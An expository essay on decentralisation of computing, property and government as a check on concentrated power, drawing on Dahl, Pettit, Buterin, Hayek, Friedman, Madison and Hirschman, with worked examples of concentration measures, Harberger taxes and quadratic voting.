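# Decentralised computing and markets as checks on concentrated power

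## What it means to limit power by spreading it

Decentralisation is the spreading of authority, property or technical control among many holders. Writers who recommend it as a safeguard against tyranny tend to picture a simple case. Suppose one family owns the only well in a dry valley. It can charge what it likes for water and tell its neighbours how to vote, because anyone who refuses goes thirsty. If twenty households each dig a well, any household that tries the same thing will lose its customers to the next well along the road. The family loses its power over the valley without anyone becoming kinder or passing a law.

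People have made the same argument about property, knowledge, communication and, more recently, computing power. To judge the argument, we need to know what kind of power the family had and what the new wells changed.

### Power, domination and concentration

In a standard definition from political science, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do (Robert Dahl, *The Concept of Power*, 1957). Dahl measured this power by how much A changes the probability that B does it. If a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99 per cent chance once the professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over his reading is 0.98. The threat is the means of that power, and the professor's right to fail students is its base. Wells, money and computers are also bases, and Dahl warned that comparing bases supports only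 an inference about who has power over whom.

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) equates A's power over B with B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. If one family owns the only well, its neighbours depend on it for water. Nineteen more wells with other owners would make them less dependent, but those wells would hardly help if they were two days' walk away.

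Under Emerson's equation, the weaker side can also gain power by cutting off the stronger side's alternatives, which requires its members to act together. Advocates of decentralisation mention this less often. If the neighbours are the family's only customers, they can bargain together, as workers do in a trade union. The reasoning that favours many sellers of water therefore also favours a single organisation of buyers.

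Power in Dahl's sense is everywhere, and much of it is harmless. The writers on tyranny worry about a narrower kind. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) draws on a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and says that one agent dominates another when it can interfere at will, or more or less at will, in the other's choices. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about the government dominates that worker even if he never does so, because the worker speaks only with his permission. By contrast, a state that fines people under laws its citizens effectively control interferes with them but does not dominate them, because it has to answer to them.

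Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, objects that this definition is far too broad to capture domination as a social reality, since even a mugger has the bare capacity to interfere. Pettit accepts that the mugger does dominate, through a passing opportunity. The disagreement matters little here, because the owners of wells and networks keep their position for years.

Concentration is the degree to which a few holders have most of some resource. It is often a fair sign of domination, but spreading a resource among thousands of holders does not help someone who can deal with only one of them. Pettit mentions the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora, however well he means. In a society of such marriages, the power of husbands is spread about as widely as it can be, with one holder per household, but each wife is still under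 the power of a single husband whom she cannot easily leave.

### Checks, diffusion and the kinds of decentralisation

People in the valley could instead have set up a court with the authority to order the gate open. The court would be a check, able to stop the family from doing what it wants, whereas extra wells are diffusion because they let many people do what the family does. Constitutions rely heavily on checks. Pettit thinks a state may lose the power to pick on individuals only if its constitution divides it into "mutually checking centers of power", with at least an independent judiciary.

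Diffusion gives no one such a veto. Each of the twenty owners can still lock a gate, and the other nineteen cannot prevent it, but a locked gate matters less when there are twenty owners. That is enough if the danger is that a holder will withhold something, but diffusion also increases the number of people who can do active harm, such as poisoning the water.

Using a technology is also different from controlling it. Millions of people may use a program that only its maker can alter or switch off. Diffusion of control means that more people can modify the technology and run it themselves.

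Engineers use "decentralised" in several further senses, and Vitalik Buterin, in his 2017 essay *The Meaning of Decentralization*, tried to sort them out. Buterin is a founder of Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central operator. He separates three axes:

- Architectural decentralisation is about machines: how many computers make up the system, and how many can break down at once before it fails.
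- Political decentralisation is about people: how many individuals or organisations ultimately control those computers.
- Logical decentralisation is about whether the system behaves like one object or a swarm. Buterin's rough test is to cut it in half, users included, and see whether both halves keep working. The English language passes. A blockchain fails, because all its users need one agreed record.

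A system can run on many machines and still be controlled by one company, as with the content delivery networks on Buterin's list. According to *Decentralisation in the blockchain space*, much of the recent effort to re-decentralise the internet rests on the assumption that many machines bring many decision-makers.

Cloudflare runs a network of machines that stand between websites and their visitors, speeding up delivery and absorbing attacks. According to the company's *500 Tbps of capacity* (2026), the network has data centres in more than 330 cities and protects over 20 per cent of the web. In August 2017, when Cloudflare already handled around a tenth of internet requests, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, cut off the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. In an email to staff published by Gizmodo, he called this "an arbitrary decision", said he had woken up in a bad mood, and added, "No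 one should have that power." Prince noted in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the terms of service let the company drop any customer at its "sole discretion".

Pettit's definition depends on whether Prince could do the same to other customers at will, regardless of whether this site deserved it. By his own account, he could. Leaving Cloudflare was also difficult. Prince wrote that online attacks had grown so large that any site that upset someone would need a giant network in front of it, and he could name only a handful of companies that had one. Cloudflare later dropped 8chan and, in 2022, Kiwi Farms. Fortune (2022) reported that the company again called its decision dangerous.

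Single control can also undo some of the protection that using many machines should give. On 18 November 2025, a database change at Cloudflare doubled the size of a configuration file. The company's systems copied the file to every machine in the network, where it exceeded a built-in limit and made the software fail. Engineers needed about three hours to get core traffic largely flowing again (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Buterin's essay calls this kind of accident common-mode failure. For example, four jet engines are safer than one, unless the same rogue employee put the same fault into all four.

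### The dispersal argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the reasoning behind the twenty wells looks like this:

1. Domination rests on control of a resource that other people cannot do without.
2. It is possible to spread that resource among independent holders.
3. The resource stays spread.
4. The holders can resist or leave, they do not collude, and nobody can coerce them one by one.
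5. The harms of spreading the resource are smaller than the harms of concentration.

In the dispersal argument, premises 1 to 4 support the claim that spreading a resource limits domination, and premise 5 turns that claim into advice.

If premise 1 is false, reformers spread the wrong thing. If a family controls the valley through a private army, new wells won't weaken its hold. Reformers also can't spread some sources of power, such as personal charm, which Dahl lists with patronage and the veto among the things a president can use to sway a senator.

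Premise 2 fails for resources that cannot be divided, such as the spring if the valley has only one. Laws and shared records are similar because everyone needs to use the same version. Buterin observes that this kind of logical centralisation makes political decentralisation harder, because people who disagree cannot simply separate. When a resource cannot be divided, the valley has to rely on checks instead.

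If premise 3 fails, dispersing power only delays its concentration. One household can gradually buy up the other wells, and many dispersed systems have concentrated again.

Premise 4 combines several conditions, and if any of them fails, domination returns even though the resource still looks spread out. The first concerns exit, which means leaving one provider or ruler for another rather than complaining or voting. On Emerson's account, exit protects people only to the extent that they can bear what they would lose by leaving.

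Buterin thinks spreading power among more people helps most against coercion. If one person runs a network and would lose $50 million by cheating, a death threat outweighs that loss. If ten people share the loss, the attacker has to threaten all ten at the same time. He also gives rough figures for physical attack: a building worth $10 million may cost $100,000 to destroy, and a building worth $1 million perhaps $30,000. On those figures, ten small buildings cost three times as much to destroy as one large building of the same total value. The protection against threats depends on the attacker having to threaten everyone at once, because an attacker who can coerce people one at a time, while the others look on, needs only enough force for one.

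Buterin is sceptical about how his own field treats collusion. Much of the argument that blockchains are safe assumes many small participants who decide independently. He asked how realistic that was when the people who controlled 90 per cent of the Bitcoin network's processing power could turn up together at the same conference.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny extends the worry about collusion to any set of people, since any of them might band together against you. If domination depends on what others could do, then everyone is always dominated, and no arrangement of power can help. Pettit answers that a group which might form is not yet an agent with power over you. Suppose a stranger walks into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the stranger if each knows that the others would back any threats he made. If they don't know this, the stranger has good reason to worry but is not yet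 dominated. Premise 4 can therefore still be true when holders of power merely might combine, but not when they already count on one another's support, even if they have never acted together.

Premise 5 can be false even when the other four are true. Having twenty separately owned wells may free the valley from the family, but it may also allow any one owner to poison the groundwater they all share. It is hard to weigh a loss of freedom under one holder against accidents and attacks from many. The answer may also differ between resources, since someone can want many independent newspapers without wanting many independent stocks of explosives.

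### Two measures of concentration

Regulators who review mergers usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each holder's percentage share. The index is close to zero when there are many small holders and 10,000 when there is only one. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* puts moderate concentration between 1,000 and 1,800 points and high concentration above that.

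The Nakamoto coefficient, a measure from the study of blockchains, is the smallest number of holders who together control enough of a system to override the rest. Srinivasan and Lee proposed it in *Quantifying Decentralization* in 2017, with a threshold of 51 per cent of the system's capacity. The University of Edinburgh's *Consensus Layer*, a set of statistics on blockchains, uses anything over 50 per cent. The share needed to override the rest depends on the system's rules.

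Suppose that five companies run a shared computer network and hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of its processing power. A majority can overrule everyone else. The HHI is

30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250.

The largest company has less than half, but the largest two together have 55 per cent, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2. The table compares this network with some others.

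| Shares of the holders (per cent) | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient (majority) |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 | 2 |
| Five holders with 20 each | 2,000 | 3 |
| Three holders with a third each | 3,333 | 2 |
| One holder with 51, forty-nine with 1 each | 2,650 | 1 |
| 55, 20, 15, 10 | 3,750 | 1 |

The two measures can disagree about which of two systems is more concentrated. The HHI is higher for three equal holders than for one holder with 51 per cent and forty-nine tiny ones. Yet the holder with 51 per cent can overrule all the others alone, while each of the three equal holders needs a partner to act. The coefficient is the better guide when the question is whether some holders can dominate others by overriding them.

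Both measures depend on knowing who the holders are. Suppose that one firm secretly runs the two largest of the five companies. An outsider using the published shares still calculates 2,250 and 2, but the network is really the one in the table's last row, with a coefficient of 1. The rule in the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* gives the same HHI more quickly, since joining holders with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab*, here 2 × 30 × 25 = 1,500. Hidden owners are a particular problem in permissionless systems, which anyone who follows the technical rules can join without approval. Trail of Bits' *Are blockchains decentralized?* (2022) reports no known way to make it costly for one party to pose as many participants in such a system without bringing in a trusted third party.

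The result also depends on what one counts. Srinivasan and Lee divided Bitcoin into subsystems, among them mining, software, developers and exchanges, and took the lowest coefficient as the figure for the whole. That figure was 1 in 2017 because most users ran the same program, Bitcoin Core, and compromising it would have compromised the network. Someone who does not consider a shared program a weakness would leave software out and get a higher number. Cloudflare's coefficient is likewise high if one counts data centres but 1 if one counts companies.

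## Markets as a limit on rulers

Market liberals apply the dispersal argument to property. They argue that if thousands of separate people own the farms, factories and newspapers, nobody can starve or silence the rest. The economist Friedrich Hayek is usually cited for this view, but people often confuse his two arguments for markets, one about what planners can know and one about what rulers can do to people. The argument about planners' knowledge doesn't depend on the one about rulers' power, so it could be true even if the other were false.

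### What the price of tin conveys

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asks how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. Statistics can't capture it either, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter to the decision. Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" should decide how to use the steamer or machine, but that person doesn't know what everyone else needs.

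Prices fill that gap, and Hayek explains how with the example of tin. If someone finds a profitable new use for tin, or a source of it disappears, the few people who know bid for the remaining tin and the price goes up. Hayek stresses that it doesn't matter which of the two happened. A canning company on another continent might never hear of the change, but it would see that tin costs more and switch some of its products to glass jars. Its orders would make glass scarcer and more expensive, so other users of glass would economise too. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although hardly any of them know why and nobody gave an order. Hayek admits that such adjustments are probably never perfect, but his argument requires only that people move in the right direction.

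Hayek was arguing against central planning. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises had argued that if the state owns all the factories and machines, nobody trades them, so they have no real prices and planners can't tell a cheap way of making something from an expensive one. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could imitate a market. It would announce a price for every good and tell managers to treat those prices as given, then raise the price of steel, for example, if it ran short and lower it if it piled up. Hayek argued that economists who start from complete information "assume the problem away", because the difficulty is getting that information from millions of people in time to use it.

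Even if Hayek is right about all this, it doesn't follow that markets limit anyone's power. He compares economic systems by how fully they use existing knowledge, so his conclusion is about waste. A planner who doesn't know enough to allocate tin well can still imprison anyone who complains. A dictator who leaves prices alone gets a richer country to tax. Hayek's argument gives the dictator a good reason to let managers make their own decisions, but if he can take those decisions back whenever he likes, he dominates the managers in Pettit's sense.

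The two arguments do meet in one case, when a ruler needs knowledge that only his managers have. He then depends on them, which by Emerson's equation gives them some power over him. How much this protects them depends on how hard their knowledge is to extract.

### Many employers, many funders

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that transferring property from private owners to the state creates a power that nobody had before, whereas socialists of the time often assumed that it would move power without increasing it. For example, if the twenty well owners in the previous section's valley merged into one company, the amount of water would stay the same, but the company could leave a household with none, which no single owner could do. Hayek writes that as long as property has many owners who act independently, nobody is tied to any one of them except by the offer of better terms.

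Hayek thought private ownership also protected people who owned nothing. He argued that a member of a small religious minority who has no property is freer if some fellow members own businesses and can hire him than if he holds a nominal share in property owned by the whole community. He also thought a millionaire employer had much less power over him than the most minor official backed by the state's force. The *Reader's Digest* condensation of *The Road to Serfdom* (Hayek, 1945) adds that where the state is the only employer, opposition means "death by slow starvation".

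Milton Friedman developed the point in the essay *Capitalism and Freedom*, which he reworked into the first chapter of his 1962 book of the same name. He asks how a socialist country could let people campaign for capitalism, even if it sincerely wanted to. The campaigners would need to earn a living, but every job would be a state job. In the book he adds that they would need money for meetings and leaflets, which would have to come from the government they opposed. He argues that radicals in a capitalist country need only persuade a few rich people, however eccentric, to fund them.

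Friedman also suggests, while speculating in an area where he has "little competence", that economic power is easier to disperse than political power. One politician's gain tends to be another's loss, since a country can't very well have two presidents, but it can have an extra millionaire without there being one fewer somewhere else. If economic power stays in separate hands from political power, it can act as a check on it. This argument is less convincing than the one about jobs, because a dissident's protection depends on how many people could employ or fund him, and that number can fall while a country grows much richer.

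Friedman's best-known example in the book is the Hollywood blacklist. In 1947 the film studios agreed not to employ communists, after Congress had questioned ten writers and directors about their politics. One of the ten, Dalton Trumbo, went on selling scripts under other names, and in 1957 he won an Academy Award as Robert Rich. Friedman regarded the blacklist as an attack on freedom and argued that it failed because producers who wanted to make money had a reason to break it. This is fair but incomplete, because the writers worked for years without credit, usually for less money, and some never recovered their careers. There were many studios, but that didn't help much for about a decade because they had colluded under pressure from politicians. Friedman's argument therefore needs premise 4, which rules out both collusion and political pressure.

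### Can computers do what prices do?

The knowledge argument rests partly on the limits of what people can collect and calculate, so better machines might weaken it. In an essay published in 1967, Lange suggested that a computer could solve the planners' equations directly, and he described the market as a calculating device from before the electronic age. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell later wrote a direct reply to Hayek, *Information and Economics*. Liberty Fund's page on *The Use of Knowledge in Society* lists it among the critical responses.

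The most famous practical attempt was in Chile, where Salvador Allende's government was nationalising much of the country's industry. In 1971 it invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to design a system for running the state's factories. The historian Eden Medina describes the result, Project Cybersyn, in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Factories sent figures on production, raw materials and absent workers by telex to Santiago, where a mainframe computer checked them for unusual changes. Beer wanted factories to keep their independence, so he designed the system to warn the factory first and higher officials only if the factory failed to solve the problem in time. During a strike by lorry owners in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short and to direct the lorries that were still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended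 the project before it was complete.

Cybersyn is weak evidence on whether Hayek was right, since it monitored factories and never came close to replacing prices, but it is better evidence about power. The network was most useful when the government needed to withstand a strike. The factories' independence was a rule in a system that the government controlled, so a later government could have changed the rule and kept the telex machines.

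Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reopen the question for AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. They model firms rather than whole economies. Suppose, for example, that a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. Each café needs a physical asset, the shop with its ovens, and an information asset, the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. The shop is worth nothing without the knowledge. Each party decides how much effort to invest, and no contract can specify that effort. They then divide the proceeds so that each party gets its Shapley value, the amount it adds to the group, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join. A manager who could run the café alone therefore receives a larger share and has more reason to learn what the neighbours like.

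If a manager's knowledge of her neighbourhood's tastes can't be transferred to headquarters, headquarters gains nothing from owning ovens that it can't use without her. Giving her the ovens increases her effort and leaves the effort of headquarters unchanged, so the managers should own the shops. This argument formally proves Hayek's conclusion. But if headquarters can use software to learn those tastes from sales records, it can own the knowledge too, and the benefits of coordinating the cafés then affect who should own them.

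Two numbers describe those benefits. Joint direction multiplies the marginal value of a manager's investment by λ, and α is the share of that value, between 0 and 1, that she could achieve on her own. With two managers, central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to increase the value of investment by more than 60 per cent. With N managers, headquarters may be able to handle information from only K of them, and the condition becomes

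λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With a hundred cafés and α again at 0.2, a λ above about 6 is enough for central ownership to win if headquarters can keep track of twenty cafés. If AI lets it keep track of all hundred, a λ of just over 1.2 is enough. Central ownership may also win below these thresholds, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, managers can't form coalitions with one another, so each either works with headquarters or stands alone. This leaves out some of the main ways separate owners coordinate. Real café owners, for example, can set up a purchasing cooperative or subscribe to the same forecasting software. The model also assumes that coordination brings gains. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's (2025) workshop slides contain a simpler version with one entrepreneur and no coordination multiplier. In that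 version, once knowledge can move, the best owner depends on whose investment is worth more, and AI doesn't favour headquarters in general.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and decided centrally what each store would stock. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. These figures fit the theory, but ordinary economies of scale would produce them too. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also say that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

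The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can move the other way. People at a franchise's headquarters often know things about marketing and supply chains that its local owners don't, while the local work is already written down in a manual. With AI, a restaurant owner could do the forecasting that used to require a large company, and might leave the chain. Goldfarb thinks this depends on many people having access to AI, which is more likely if several developers compete. He is also wary of drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms.

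Neither side makes much of what the model implies about power. The manager's share depends on what she could earn if she left, so her knowledge protects her as well as making her useful. If the company can copy her knowledge, she loses some of that protection, even if the chain becomes more efficient and she keeps her job. Similarly, a government with computers good enough to overcome Hayek's argument about tin would need its people less, and his argument about power would matter more.

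### Testing the link with political freedom

Friedman said he knew of no society with a large measure of political freedom that lacked something like a private enterprise economy. Researchers call the idea that political freedom requires economic freedom the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis. If it is right, few countries should have a lot of political freedom and little economic freedom. Lawson and Clark (2010) tested this in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, using ratings of both kinds of freedom for up to 123 countries, going back as far as 1970. They found relatively few such countries, and fewer over time. They also follow individual countries on different paths; the paper's listed subjects are Venezuela, Israel, Chile, Taiwan and Singapore.

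The hypothesis predicts a nearly empty category, but so do other explanations. Political freedom might lead to economic freedom, for instance because elected rulers who face competition adopt better institutions, or because checks and balances make it harder to use the state for private gain. *Regime Stability and Economic Freedom* (2015) lists both mechanisms. Friedman himself gives an example of political freedom limiting economic planning. After the Second World War, Britain's Labour government took the power to control which jobs people could take, and popular objections led to the repeal of that power.

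Capitalism and political freedom might also occur together because something else causes both. Frederic Pryor (2010), in *Capitalism And Freedom?*, found that indices of the two were highly correlated around the year 2000, but that changes within countries during the nineteenth century went against Friedman's claim that political freedom requires capitalism. Pryor's explanation is that both go with factors such as the population's level of education, so they appear together without one being necessary for the other. The nineteenth-century evidence seems to me the most damaging of the results for Friedman, because a claim about what freedom requires ought to hold as countries change, not only when we compare them at one date.

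The definition of economic freedom also matters. Hayek's claim was about state ownership and control. He had no objection to limits on working hours or to an extensive system of social services, so a high-tax democracy such as Denmark is not a counterexample. Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2024), in *You have nothing to lose but your chains?*, test this version of the claim by comparing state ownership of the economy with civil liberties, using data from the Varieties of Democracy project. They find that some countries combined extensive state ownership with political freedom for a time, but none did so continuously. Kapas and Czegledi, in *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders*, defend a similarly modest claim, that countries need economic freedom to keep political freedom once they have it. They apply this only to societies where access to political and economic organisations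 is open rather than restricted by elites.

Market economies under authoritarian rule don't refute these claims. Friedman said capitalism was necessary for political freedom but not sufficient, and gave Fascist Italy, Franco's Spain and Tsarist Russia as examples of private enterprise without political freedom. He thought their citizens were still freer than people under totalitarian rule. According to the Dallas Fed, he believed economic freedom would put pressure on political systems to open up. Taiwan and South Korea became democracies after decades of growth under authoritarian governments, but China has not. Econlib's *Capitalism and Freedom* (2024) calls China the worst case for Friedman but still finds gains as well as losses, since people there can more easily choose where to live, travel and start businesses.

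Hong Kong partly shows why dispersed ownership can fail to restrain a ruler. It stood at or near the top of the Fraser Institute's economic freedom ranking for decades. Jimmy Lai, the kind of funder Friedman described, used the fortune he made in clothing to found *Apple Daily*, a newspaper that criticised Beijing. In June 2021 the authorities arrested its executives and froze the company's assets, and the paper closed within about a week. Hong Kong still had thousands of other business owners, but the government had to act against only one, and the others had good reason to keep quiet. Private property can support dissent only while courts or voters can stop the state from taking it.

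### Private rulers

Friedman says that other employers protect a worker from coercion by her current one. How well they protect her depends on how many there are. José Azar and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration in US Labor Markets*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for online job vacancies by occupation and local area. The average was 4,378, equivalent to about 2.3 employers with equal shares of the vacancies. Small local markets pull that average up and contain far fewer workers than the big cities, so the typical worker has more choice than this. Even so, a nurse in a town with one hospital may have to move to find another employer.

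The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Private Government* (2017), argues that most American workplaces are governments. Managers give orders, punish disobedience, and can often dismiss people for what they say or do outside work, while workers have no say in choosing their managers. The economist Tyler Cowen replies in the same book that employers compete for staff and that many workers get more freedom and dignity from their jobs than Anderson allows. Anderson argues that workers can be subject to an employer's rule even if they are free to quit, just as Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

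Her comparison is unfair in that changing jobs is usually easier than changing countries, but it correctly distinguishes exit from accountability. A worker who can easily find an equally good job has little to fear from her manager, even though he doesn't answer to her, while one who would lose her health insurance or visa along with her job has a great deal to fear. Hayek accepted that private economic power can be a means of coercion, but replied that it is never control over a person's whole life. That is a good reason to prefer many employers to one state employer, but a weaker reply to someone who wants workers to have both a choice of employers and some say over how those employers treat them.

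In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that large companies could keep one another in check because powerful sellers tend to give rise to strong buyers. Trade unions faced the steel companies, and grocery chains faced the food manufacturers. He called this countervailing power and wanted the government to help groups that had too little of it, such as farm workers. This is Emerson's coalition of the weak on a national scale. However, two powerful groups may do better by sharing the gains than by fighting. Hayek had already complained in the condensed *Road to Serfdom* that organised capital and privileged groups of workers were dividing monopoly profits between them at everyone else's expense.

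Companies can also have power over governments. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out that politicians need businesses to invest and hire. If owners expect a new law to reduce their profits, they invest less, unemployment rises, and the government becomes unpopular. Nobody has to organise this, so spreading ownership among more people wouldn't prevent it. Friedman could reply that this is the kind of check on rulers he wanted, but it restrains an elected government that wants to reduce pollution as well as a dictator who wants to confiscate factories.

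Wealth can buy influence more directly, through lobbying and control of the media. Market liberals answer that a smaller state would have fewer favours to sell. Hayek blamed much of the monopoly of his time on tariffs and government support for cartels, and he wanted the state to break monopolies up. But someone has to keep the state small and make it act against its richest citizens. *Political Capitalism* (2015) examines 100 countries from 1971 to 2010 and finds that income inequality reduces economic freedom, while economic freedom has no causal effect on inequality. It attributes this to rich elites using their political power to restrict markets and protect their own position. If so, unequal ownership can undermine the free markets that Hayek and Friedman relied on, and premise 3 fails for political reasons even where competition works well at first.

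### A tax and a vote designed against accumulation

Some economists have tried to design property and voting rules that resist the accumulation of power. The economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner developed two of the best-known mechanisms in their book *Radical Markets* (2018). In *Liberation Through Radical Decentralization*, Weyl and Vitalik Buterin worry about elites monopolising technology but don't want to retreat from markets.

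The first is the Harberger tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, who proposed a version for property taxes in the 1960s. Owners name a price for what they own, pay a yearly tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. If a well is worth $100,000 to its owner and the tax is 5 per cent, she pays $5,000 a year when she names its true value. Naming $60,000 would save her $2,000 in tax, but if there is an 8 per cent chance of a buyer at that price, she has an expected loss of $3,200, because a sale would bring her $40,000 less than the well is worth to her. Naming $150,000 would cost her an extra $2,500 in tax, and if the chance of a buyer at that price is 3 per cent, her expected gain from a sale is only $1,500. Of the three prices, the true value leaves her best off on average.

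It isn't always the best policy. Let *v* be the owner's value, *p* the price she names, *t* the tax rate, and *q(p)* the chance that someone will buy at that price. Her expected payoff is

q(p)·p + (1 − q(p))·v − t·p.

The slope of this expression at *p = v* is *q(v) − t*, so she does best by naming her true value only when the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at that value. If the tax rate is lower, she names too high a price, and if it is higher, too low.

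Now suppose that one family wants to own all twenty wells, and that each is worth $300,000 to it as part of a monopoly. To stop others from buying wells back cheaply, the family has to declare a price near $300,000 for each one, and its tax on all twenty comes to about $300,000 a year. Twenty separate owners would pay $100,000 in total. The tax makes hoarding more expensive, but a family that earns enough from its monopoly can pay it.

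A worse problem is that the tax would weaken the protection property gives to dissent. A rich politician could buy a hostile newspaper's printing press at the price its owner had named, and a poor newspaper couldn't afford the tax on a higher price. The tax keeps property changing hands by making ownership less secure, but Hayek's argument relies on that security. Owners would also have less reason to improve things they might have to sell, and the state would have to collect the tax and enforce the sales.

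The second mechanism, quadratic voting, lets people buy extra votes at a rising price, with *n* votes costing *n*² dollars or credits. Suppose nine households are voting on a mill. Seven would each gain $10 from it and two would each lose $50, so the mill would do more harm than good. It wins an ordinary vote by seven to two. If the households can instead buy votes, and each thinks one more vote has a 20 per cent chance of changing the result, a household that stands to gain $10 values an extra vote at $2. The *n*th vote adds roughly 2*n* dollars to the bill, so that household buys one vote, for $1. A household that stands to lose $50 values an extra vote at $10 and buys five, for $25. The mill loses by ten votes to seven.

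The rising price also makes it harder for one rich person to dominate. Someone who spends $10,000 gets 100 votes, and 101 people who spend a dollar each can outvote him. But a billionaire would hardly notice $10,000, and a dollar matters more to a poor voter than to a rich one. Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the rich voter's advantage. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives did this in 2019, giving each member 100 tokens to spend on ranking bills. Credits show which issues a voter cares about most, but not whether she cares more about politics as a whole than her neighbour does.

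Quadratic voting is especially vulnerable to people who act together or pretend to be several people. Ten votes cost one person $100, but ten people who buy one vote each pay only $10 in total. A rich voter can therefore save $90 by reimbursing nine others for voting his way, or by inventing nine false identities. Ordinary elections guard against false identities with an electoral register, which permissionless systems lack.

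## Divided government, exit and competing protection agencies

Private property rights need someone to enforce them, and whoever can do that can usually take the property too. The authorities who closed *Apple Daily* ran the same police force that protected every other business in Hong Kong. Many writers have therefore proposed dividing authority itself, among the offices of one government, among many governments or, most radically, among firms that sell protection. These proposals all rely on premise 4 of the dispersal argument, that separate holders can stand up to one another and won't collude.

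### Ambition against ambition

James Madison helped draft the United States Constitution and defended it in newspaper essays in 1787 and 1788. In one of them, *Federalist 10*, he worried about factions, meaning groups of citizens who share a passion or interest that goes against other people's rights. The majority can outvote a minority faction, but voting can't stop a faction that is itself the majority. Madison didn't expect morality or religion to restrain such a faction either, because he thought they restrained individuals poorly and had even less effect on groups as they grew.

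Madison's remedy was a larger country. If a small republic has three trades of equal size, any two of them can combine to tax the third. With fifty trades, a majority takes twenty-six, and Madison thought people scattered over a large territory would struggle to discover that they agreed, let alone act on it. This reversed the traditional view that a free republic had to be small. But the remedy works only while combining is difficult, and in the 1790s Madison organised a national party with Thomas Jefferson.

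In *Federalist 51*, Madison wanted the people in each branch of government to have both "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The president's veto is one such means. The Constitution also forbids Congress to cut a judge's salary, because a legislature with that power would control the judge. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it in two. The states and the national government would also watch each other.

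The motive is ambition, which Madison wrote "must be made to counteract ambition". Officeholders needn't be virtuous, but they must want power for their own office, so that a senator minds when the president takes over the Senate's work. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that political parties had largely broken this link between politicians' ambition and the power of their office. Senators from the president's party often gain more from his success than from the Senate's authority, so the branches check each other mainly when different parties hold them. Premise 4 rules out this kind of collusion, which needs no conspiracy because members of a party already count on one another's support.

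Even when the checks work, they protect the parts of a government from one another and may do nothing for the people under any one part. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that American federalism had mainly benefited white Southerners, whose state governments were free to oppress Black people, first under slavery and then under segregation. Power was well divided between Washington and the states, but a Black farmer in Mississippi could not vote out his state government.

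### Leaving and complaining

Black Southerners could sometimes leave. About six million moved out of the South between 1910 and 1970, and several Southern states tried to stop the agents who recruited them for jobs in the North.

The economist Albert Hirschman asked what such departures do to the place people leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished exit from voice, which means staying and trying to change things by complaining, protesting or voting. He had seen in Nigeria that exit does not always lead to improvement, although economists tended to think it was enough because a firm that loses customers has to improve. The Nigerian state railway went on giving poor service despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to the lorries and no longer complained, and the railway could rely on public money to cover its losses.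 Hirschman noted that some Latin American rulers had similarly encouraged their opponents to go into exile, which reduced criticism at home.

East Germany shows that exit can either weaken or strengthen opposition. Around three million people left before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, including many likely opponents. In 1989, when Hungary opened its border with Austria, thousands more escaped that way. This time the departures showed the people who remained how weak the government was, and crowds in Leipzig chanted that they were staying. Hirschman returned to the subject in 1993 and concluded that exit and voice could reinforce each other. West Germany also treated East Germans as its own citizens when they arrived, an advantage that most people who want to leave a dictatorship don't have.

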